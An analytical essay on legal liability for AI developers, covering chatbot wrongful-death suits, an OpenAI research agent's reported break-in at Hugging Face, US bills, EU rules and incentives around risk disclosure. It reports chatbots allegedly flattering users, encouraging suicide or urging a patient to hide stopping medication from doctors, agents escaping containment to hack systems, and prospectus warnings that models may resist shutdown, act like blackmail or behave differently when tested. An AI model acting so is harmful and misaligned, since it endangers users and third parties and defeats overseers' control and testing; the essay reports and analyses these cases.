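If the model is a product, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after he killed himself at 16. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI*, among other things, that ChatGPT failed to disengage. The obvious alternative design is a chatbot that ends a conversation about suicide and directs the user to help.

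In February 2026, the San Francisco court grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the twelve, including five about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Several claimants object to ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The grouping lets one judge manage the cases together and is not a ruling on their merits. No ruling on the merits of *Raine* had been reported by early December 2026.

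A suit filed in October 2026 offers a more specific alternative design. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT wrote her a 25-day schedule for stopping it and urged her not to tell her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Under those rules, users could not override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice had lower authority.

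This is good evidence that OpenAI could have built a firmer rule, but weaker evidence that a ban on all prescription advice would have been reasonable, because a court also has to consider what people would lose. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. The family would have an easier case for a narrower rule, such as one against helping a patient hide a change in medication from her doctor.

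### Harm to strangers

Setzer, Raine and Wan all used the chatbots themselves, but Suzanne Adams was a third party. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued the company in federal court.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the second suit as a duplicate. He refused in April 2026, because a design that encourages someone to harm others is not necessarily the same as one that encourages self-harm (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He did not decide whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty of care. Her estate's case is now among those in San Francisco.

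Another test is *St. Clair v. X.AI*, in which a woman is suing over sexually explicit images of her that the company's chatbot made at other users' request. She named only the developer as a defendant, and her claims include design defect and negligence, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

The kind of injury may matter more than whether the claimant was a customer. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York product law requires physical injury. The hospital group's ruined machines would count as property damage. A claimant with only emotional distress or lost income has a much harder case.

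### When the user commits a crime

OpenAI is also defending several suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it told the court that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Survivors and victims' families amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The reports do not mention a ruling on either request.

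OpenAI's first argument is only a partial answer. Courts that apply the modern rule ask whether this sort of misuse was foreseeable, and a company can foresee that some users will plan violence even if it doesn't know which ones. The argument about factual information is stronger, since the shooter might have found the same facts in a library. It would be much weaker in the hospital attack, where the model wrote new software for the criminal.

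### Tracing the harm to the model

A claimant also has to prove that the model caused the harm, and some victims will not know that AI was involved. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced the software registry RubyGems to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI has said it is investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A business that lost money in such an attack might need outside experts just to find out whom to sue.

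In the chatbot cases, the logs show what the model wrote, but the families have to prove that the death would not have happened without those messages. OpenAI can point to a user's existing illness or to other influences. No court has tested the evidence on this question in a reported ruling.

### Free speech and Section 230

Section 230 covers only what other people post on a platform. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that Section 230 is generally thought not to apply to generative AI, because the company's own model helps produce the content.

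Claimants have also got around Section 230 in suits against social media companies by suing over design instead of content. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and in June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the claimant, regardless of the content. The case did not concern an AI model, and Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the verdict.

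The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Character Technologies argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide (AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*). Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a model's output is speech. FIRE, a free speech group, calls her analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

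That criticism has some merit, because a chatbot's design largely consists of how it talks. A court can separate a missing age check from the content of a conversation, but it will struggle to separate flattery from that content. The defense is much weaker when an agent breaks into a network, because damaging a server does not communicate anything.

### Suits by state attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on theories of product liability and failure to warn.

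A state that sues under consumer protection law can avoid some of the hurdles. It generally has to prove that the company misled people or treated them unfairly, but not that a particular conversation caused a particular death. These suits often end in penalties and court orders, however, so a family that wants compensation may still need its own claim. The states' allegations, like the families', remained unproven in early December.

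### Agents that escaped during testing

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems in the July 2026 break-in, and has attributed the activity mainly to a research model it used only internally. Nobody outside OpenAI had asked for the attack, so the company could not blame a criminal or a careless customer. The acknowledgment would also make causation much easier to prove.

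In *Panel*, Keith (2026) describes a panel at which speakers asked whether OpenAI had isolated and monitored its agents properly and responded quickly enough. Those are questions about negligence. The table compares the claims available under existing law.

| Claim | How well it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Well, if OpenAI's containment or monitoring was careless | The cost of investigating and repairing a breach may count as a purely financial loss |
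| Product liability | Poorly | OpenAI had not sold or released the research model |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Possibly | Courts rarely add activities to the list |
| Federal computer hacking law | It covers break-ins | The main statute requires intent |
| Consumer protection law | Officials could investigate OpenAI's practices and public statements | Penalties might not compensate Hugging Face |

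More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That could be true if the developer took reasonable care, or if the victim lost only money. But a hospital group would have an ordinary negligence claim if a carelessly contained agent ruined its machines.

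### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

The hospital group would have difficulty finding out what the developer did wrong. A judge can end a negligence case before trial if the claimant has no evidence of carelessness. Product law already relaxes this requirement for some malfunctions. If a new kettle explodes on first use, a jury can infer that it was defective even if nobody can identify the faulty part.

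Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to adopt a similar rule for negligence. It would apply in two situations:

- The model behaved in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime.
- The model clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect.

In either situation, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care, so this is not strict liability. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can already reason this way in some cases. For example, if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

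The rule would suit the runaway agent case well. The hospital group would show that the agent broke in and destroyed its equipment, and the developer would then have a strong reason to produce its containment tests. The hospital group would also have more leverage in settlement talks, because the developer could no longer count on ending the case early. The main danger is that hindsight would sway the jury.

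The rule is less clearly helpful when a criminal asks a model for malicious software. A model that does what its user wants has not malfunctioned in the same way, though the hospital group could argue that people legitimately expect a model to refuse such requests.

Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injuries if the model's behavior closely resembled serious human wrongdoing. Hugging Face could then claim the cost of dealing with a break-in, even if no equipment was damaged. He prefers these changes to replacing negligence with strict liability, partly because negligence takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer.

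### A bill to make models products

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, would remove the first obstacle by declaring frontier models to be products, even when a company supplies them as a service. Unlike the institute's strict liability bill, it would apply to harms of any size, but the claimant would have to prove a defect. The institute calls this requirement "a significant hurdle" in its summary of the strict liability bill.

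The product bill would lower the hurdle. Courts would consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop the model, whether its safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to evade them, and whether the developer had tested it properly. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If records were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

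A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) would not count, nor would a change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that publishes a model for download might therefore remain liable after someone removes the safeguards.

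The bill has two weaknesses. Its definition of a frontier model is based on what the model can do and sets no minimum for cost or computing power, so it could include small companies' models as those improve. The bill also keeps the existing tests for a defect, which courts developed for products that a company had sold or distributed. A developer could argue that they don't apply to an agent it is still testing.

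### The European rules

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats standalone software as a product and subjects it to strict liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This includes AI systems that run in the cloud. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

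The directive also makes proof easier. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. American claimants already have broad rights of this kind, but many Europeans do not. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company failed to disclose the relevant evidence.
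- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

Companies also have several defenses. They are not liable if they never placed the product on the market, or if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer can't use its own ignorance to establish the second defense, which member states can remove. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

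The hospital group could not claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as scanners and servers. A patient injured when the machines failed could claim if the attack came through a defective model that was on the market, and the criminal's involvement would not reduce what the developer owed her. If an agent escaped from a test before release, the patient could not use the directive either, though both she and the hospital group could still sue under national negligence law.

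### Proposals in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed federal laws that would make it easier to sue AI developers. None of the four in the table had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What the claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | A defect, a lack of reasonable care or a broken warranty |
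| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Senator Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Much the same |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy (Democrat) | That the developer failed to provide reasonable safeguards against hacking when it had reason to know what its agent could do |
| CLAIM Act | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | That the developer's AI caused the harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |

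The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would treat every AI system as a product and let people sue in federal court. Claimants could recover for financial loss and emotional distress as well as physical injury. To show that a design was defective, they would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Courts could infer a defect from the circumstances, much as Ramakrishnan suggests for negligence. Another clause would impose strict liability for a product that was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, so an agent still in testing might again fall outside the law.

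The Act would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. States could still give injured people more protection than the federal law.

Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft has similar liability rules. It would also repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

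The Hawley–Murphy bill comes closest to covering what happened to Hugging Face, because it addresses the intent requirement in the hacking law. Developers could face civil and criminal liability for missing safeguards, and so could anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The hospital group would still have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, but not that anyone intended the agent to break in.

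Trahan's draft, released in October, goes further by making developers liable even if they were careful. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue.

Democrats were preparing more bills on company liability after winning both houses of Congress in November, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. The bills would normally need President Trump's signature. Bessent and Sacks have both argued that liability works better than new rules, but they were defending existing liability laws.

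## Does fear of liability make developers overstate dangers or hide them?

The bills before Congress would make it easier to sue a developer after its AI has hurt someone. The prospect of lawsuits can also affect what the developer tells people beforehand. The developer might warn of every danger it can think of so that nobody can accuse it of keeping quiet, or it might say as little as possible and avoid looking for dangers.

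### Warnings to users

Product law gives manufacturers a reason to warn too much, because a missing warning can make a product defective and adding one costs almost nothing. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her right forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The label mentioned the danger, but a jury found the warning inadequate, and she won more than $6 million from the manufacturer. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court let the judgment stand even though the FDA had approved the label.

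Drug labels have become very long. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, used software to count the side effects on 5,602 American labels. The average label listed about 70, and the longest listed 525. Duke thought many of these warnings had more to do with avoiding lawsuits than with real toxicity. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a count why a company added each item, and widely used drugs also generate more reports of side effects.

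Fear of lawsuits can make people overcautious in what they do as well as in what they say. Studdert and colleagues (2005), in *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties that attract many claims. Of these, 93% reported practicing defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. Doctors angry about their insurance premiums may exaggerate in a survey, so evidence about actual treatment is more useful.

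In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) provide some evidence on how immunity from lawsuits affects medical care. Service members can't sue over careless treatment in American military hospitals, but their families can. When the military closed some base hospitals, service members moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they called the evidence suggestive. This gives some support to a waiver, because the extra care that lawsuits encouraged seems to have achieved little. But military doctors still answer to their superiors and to licensing boards, and AI developers have no close equivalent.

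A chatbot that adds a disclaimer to every answer, or refuses medical questions, is the AI version of this behavior. The duty to warn is a much weaker explanation for talk of human extinction. A useful warning describes a specific hazard in time for the user to avoid it. An executive's essay about runaway agents doesn't do that for someone asking about a prescription, and the hospital group in the earlier example isn't a user. A warning also doesn't generally excuse a design the company could reasonably have made safer.

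### Warnings to investors

The law on selling shares gives companies a stronger reason to describe the worst case. Before a company first offers shares to the public, it files a registration statement, including a prospectus for investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement contains a false claim about something important or leaves out an important fact the company had to disclose. The company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, although its directors and the banks selling the shares can. Buyers can recover their losses, minus any part the company proves had another cause. If they paid more than the offering price, their losses are measured from the offering price.

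Anthropic raised $93.5 billion in November 2026 by selling shares at $83 each, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). If the price fell by half because of a danger the company had not disclosed, buyers could claim up to $41.50 a share, or about $47 billion for the whole offering.

Exaggerating a danger carries much less legal risk than hiding one. In the 1960s, an antitrust settlement required Blue Chip Stamps to offer retailers cheap shares. One retailer, Manor Drug Stores, later alleged that Blue Chip had written a deliberately gloomy prospectus so that retailers would refuse the shares and it could sell them to the public for more. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Manor couldn't sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud because it had never bought or sold the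 shares.

But exaggeration can be expensive in other ways. If gloomy language had reduced Anthropic's offering price by 5%, the company would have raised about $4.7 billion less. Vague warnings don't always protect a company either. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if that risk has already happened.

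Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September. About 80 of its 261 pages covered risks, compared with 48 on the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail. It also admitted that a model's awareness of being tested places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the version Anthropic published on October 26, risks took up 93 of 335 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

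Securities law can't fully explain the length of Anthropic's risk section. SpaceX, which owns xAI's business, listed its shares in June under the same law and gave about 38 of its prospectus's 277 pages to risks. That is 14%, half the proportion in Anthropic's. SpaceX's risks are different because it also sells rockets and satellite service, but Anthropic evidently chose to disclose more than a leading rival did.

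In its prospectus, Anthropic described catastrophe largely as a business problem. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it warned, for example, that a serious incident at any developer could lead to a public backlash and new regulations that "could adversely affect our business". After a close reading, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down the danger. He found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The prospectus, written under threat of lawsuits, was therefore long and wide-ranging, but milder than what some of the company's own researchers were saying in public.

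### Warnings as a bargaining tool

Bessent and Sacks suspect instead that companies emphasize catastrophic risks to win a liability shield, or an approval process that would replace product liability. Donald Kendal's RedState article, which compares AI companies to vaccine makers, gives the fullest version of this theory.

Overstating dangers to limit liability makes sense only if a company wants a waiver, lawmakers respond to fear by protecting it, and the warning does the company more good with lawmakers than harm in court.

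OpenAI did support SB 3444 for a time, but its reported arguments for the bill were not about impending disaster. Anthropic gave more prominent warnings, yet it opposed the bill. Amodei's November proposal would leave tort liability in place, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, also notes. These positions give no sign that Anthropic is using fear to get a waiver.

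The political response also suggests that the strategy works poorly. After the September warnings, Bessent refused to consider a shield, and members of Congress drafted bills that would expand developers' liability. Kendal's vaccine example doesn't fit well either, because the manufacturers had not won protection by warning that vaccines might cause human extinction.

In the post that Townhall quotes, Sacks wrote that after the Hugging Face break-in it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability. This is awkward for his own argument, because it describes liability and customer pressure working as they should. A company that slows down because a cyberattack could cost it a fortune is responding to a real danger, even if its motive is selfish. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks called the wider fear of AI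 a "panic" and said companies should make their products safe instead of frightening the public. That is good advice about products, but a company could also avoid frightening the public by withholding bad test results.

Other critics think the companies want protection from competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares them to brand-name drug makers that design an approval process that generic drug makers can't afford. It objects to Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent tests. Expensive rules could keep small rivals out even if every developer stayed fully liable, so this theory doesn't require a waiver and fits Anthropic's behavior better than the liability theory does. But someone who sincerely feared these models would probably ask for the same tests.

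### When a warning becomes evidence

Lawsuits also give companies a reason to keep quiet about dangers. Suppose a swarm of Anthropic's agents wrecks the hospital group's machines in the spring of 2027. The group's lawyers would show the jury Amodei's essay from the previous September, in which he warned that such a swarm might soon take over the internet. Anthropic could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If it had gone ahead without adequate safeguards, the essay could also support punitive damages by showing that the company knew about the risk.

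Anthropic's prospectus creates the same problem. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that the company told investors the effects of regular use on mental health are "not yet fully understood" and that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release. Those statements help protect Anthropic from shareholder claims, but a family suing over a chatbot could quote them. Before the filing, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) warned that a frank prospectus would give claimants' lawyers evidence to use, while the public statements of Anthropic's own researchers would contradict a less frank one.

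Still, a general warning proves fairly little. The hospital group would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and an essay about the whole industry doesn't show that. A memo reporting that this agent had escaped this containment system a month earlier would be far more damaging. Executives can therefore discuss extinction with little legal risk, while an engineer's note about a faulty test environment could cost the company a lot of money. Fear of liability seems more likely to suppress the specific results that would help outsiders judge the danger.

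### The advantage of not knowing

Ramakrishnan argues that companies already have reasons not to study their products' dangers too closely, because bad results scare customers and attract scrutiny, and that lawsuits add to those reasons. A company that investigates may produce the evidence a claimant needs to prove that the product caused the harm. The same records show that the company knew about the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. The company can cite its research as proof of care, but it can't be sure that a jury will agree.

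He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for chemicals or cars, whose makers have to answer to regulators about testing and safety. Society also relies on AI developers to discover what their models can do, because they have most of the expertise and the best access.

In the earlier example, a containment system costing $10 million a year cuts the yearly chance of a $1.2 billion attack from 2% to 0.5%. Now suppose the developer learns of the problem only if it runs a free test. The hospital group's chances of winning are invented for illustration.

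| What the developer does | Yearly chance of an attack | Hospital group's chance of winning | Expected damages plus safeguard, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 2% | 50% | $12 million |
| Tests, publishes the result and buys the system, and the jury gives it credit | 0.5% | 30% | $11.8 million |
| Does the same, but the jury focuses on how much it knew | 0.5% | 70% | $14.2 million |
| Tests, hides the result, and nobody finds out | 2% | 50% | $12 million |
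| Tests and hides the result, but it comes out in court and the jury adds $2.4 billion in punitive damages | 2% | 100% | $72 million |

If the developer expects an unsympathetic jury, it saves $2.2 million a year by never testing, although testing and fixing the problem would prevent $18 million of expected harm. Hiding a bad result is never cheaper than not having one. It is cheaper than disclosing the result and facing an unsympathetic jury only if the chance of exposure after an attack is below about 4%. Few companies could count on so low a chance, since former employees can talk and courts can order companies to hand over documents. A developer that never tests has no bad results to expose, so skipped research is a bigger worry than hidden results.

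Strict liability only partly solves this problem, because evidence of carelessness could still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain. Ramakrishnan also describes a case where strict liability makes things worse than negligence does. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs of what users do, while one that publishes the model for download leaves victims with little proof of which model an attacker used. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer a reason to choose the riskier release, but only under negligence can a court hold that choice against it.

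He suggests that legislatures make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had hired no such experts. In the example, a 20% surcharge on damages would raise the expected cost for a developer that never tested to $14.4 million, just enough to make testing worthwhile even with an unsympathetic jury. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough, which is one reason he also wants outside checks before harm occurs.

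The incentive he describes is real, but his evidence comes from research on toxic substances and other products rather than AI companies. Developers have disclosed some embarrassing failures, including the break-in at Hugging Face, though OpenAI would have struggled to keep that one secret because another company was the victim. Illinois now requires large developers to report critical incidents and undergo outside audits, which weakens his point about the lack of regulation.

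### Candor under a waiver

A waiver with an exception for recklessness, like the one in SB 3444, would not solve this problem, because recklessness usually requires knowledge of the risk, and a company's own records can show that it knew. Complete immunity would give the company less to fear from those records, because it couldn't be sued.

A waiver of this kind gives developers more reason to stay ignorant of dangers than ordinary negligence law does, where a jury can treat the failure to test as careless. SB 3444 would have offset this somewhat by requiring summaries of test results, but the developer could largely decide what to test.

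The table compares what a developer gains or loses from its public statements.

| | Full liability | Waiver with an exception for recklessness | While lawmakers are considering a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overstates the danger | Gives claimants evidence of foresight and may scare customers, but protects it from investors' claims | Adds little legal risk unless the warning helps to prove recklessness | Might win protection, or might persuade lawmakers to make it pay more |
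| It is accurate | Gives claimants evidence, but can also show care and help users avoid harm | Fairly safe if it acts on what it found | Lets lawmakers judge how much protection it needs |
| It conceals the danger | Saves money unless the truth comes out, then risks punitive damages | Has a strong reason to hide proof that it knew | Makes the product look safe, which weakens the argument that ordinary liability would ruin it |

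Overstating the danger to win a waiver is risky. Suppose the developer that never tested announces an alarming estimate, which raises the hospital group's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The developer's expected damages rise from $12 million to $16.8 million a year unless the waiver passes, in which case it owes nothing. If the waiver had no chance of passing without the announcement, the announcement saves the developer money only if it raises that chance to at least 29%. The developer would also have to tell lawmakers that its product is too dangerous to insure while telling customers that it is safe to use.

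### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

Medicine offers some evidence that openness need not lead to more lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) examined the system's records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Liability costs fell by more than half.

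The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were declining elsewhere in Michigan too, so the program may have caused only part of the decline. But the results are hard to reconcile with the fear that admitting mistakes would lead to many more claims.

Doctors' attitudes to disclosing errors also seem to depend less on the threat of lawsuits than one might expect. Gallagher and colleagues (2006), in *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients*, surveyed 2,637 doctors, and 98% said they supported telling patients about serious errors. Doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive, and Americans held similar views to Canadians, who work under a less threatening malpractice system. However, supporting disclosure in a survey is easier than admitting a mistake to a patient.

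An AI developer could copy part of the Michigan program. After a small incident, it could tell the hospital group what its agent had done and offer to pay for the damage. That would be much harder after a disaster with thousands of victims, when an early admission could determine whether the company survived. The Michigan hospitals also disclosed harm that had already happened to a known patient. Ramakrishnan is mainly worried about risks that nobody has investigated yet, and the study has no evidence on those.

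### Sincere and strategic warnings

A warning deserves more trust if the speaker first gave it before having anything to gain. Amodei says he began working on AI risks in 2016, about five years before Anthropic was founded and a decade before the argument over waivers. That makes it less likely that he invented the danger to get legal protection. He may still find the warnings useful now, since Anthropic has attracted staff and customers through its reputation for safety.

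Another test is whether the company gives anything up. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, and InfoCom reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. This looks like a real sacrifice, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to the German stock report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). The report lists other possible causes, including rumors of strong sales and the shares' addition to major stock indexes, so the rise doesn't prove that caution is profitable. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety work, which is a small share for a company that thinks its technology could end humanity.

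Employees who resign have less reason to help a company get a waiver. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the AI industry on September 8, 2026, writing that his former employers were "gambling with our lives" and that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt". The next day, Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger gave the 10% extinction estimate that Bessent later cited and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

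State of AI argues persuasively that no bank preparing a $2 trillion stock offering would have wanted those statements weeks before the sale. Hubinger's statement was also legally risky, because a claimant could use it as evidence of what Anthropic's senior staff knew. People don't usually volunteer damaging admissions unless they believe them.

Researchers outside the companies provide a better check, but experts with no stake are hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that former lab employees founded and staff many of the leading independent testing groups, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still hold shares in their old employers. The groups also depend on the labs for access to models. Sacks makes a similar complaint about METR, the best-known of these groups. Such ties would normally encourage people to play down the danger, so they are a better reason to doubt an evaluator's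 reassurance than to dismiss its warning. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which also warned about losing control of AI, had 25 authors, mostly academics, and called for developers to face more accountability.

None of these tests can show that a warning is correct. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something that has never happened. He considers the risk from current models low, and other serious researchers put the risk from future models close to zero. Coxon made a claim that is somewhat easier to check when he told the Wall Street Journal that, in the most aggressive scenarios, events could be out of control by the end of 2027.

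## What arrangements lie between full liability and a waiver?

In the 1950s, Congress also had to write liability rules for a disaster whose likelihood nobody knew, a nuclear reactor accident. Power companies wanted to build reactors, but private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per plant. Congress limited the companies' liability and set up other funding to compensate victims. It later made different arrangements for vaccines and rockets.

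### Nuclear plants

Under the original Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance. In 1975, Congress began to replace that promise with the industry's own money. In 2024, it extended the Act for another forty years. Victims of a reactor accident now collect in this order:

1. The plant's owner must carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site.
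2. If claims exceed that, the owners of all the country's large reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments. With roughly 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion.
3. Beyond a little over $16 billion, the companies owe nothing. Congress has promised to look for a way to compensate the remaining victims but has set aside no money for it.

After a serious enough accident, the owner of a nuclear plant can't escape liability by proving that it was careful. Its insurance also covers its suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whether a faulty valve or a tired operator caused the accident. The owner needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at each plant.

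The biggest American claim on this system followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers began giving families money for evacuation costs within days and eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, without drawing on the industry pool.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has been several times the American limit. The subsidy's size is hard to estimate because it depends on how often such accidents happen. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year, but other economists corrected their method and got about $2 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at $600,000.

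### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault fund, which pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless.

A family that believes a vaccine injured its child files a claim against the government in a federal court in Washington. An official table lists recognized injuries and how soon each must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If the injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the family has to prove that it did. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death. It also usually pays the family's lawyer, even if the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable.

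The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot carries a tax of $2.25. Manufacturers pay the tax and include it in their prices. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. In return for their protection, manufacturers must get a license from the FDA and report suspected side effects.

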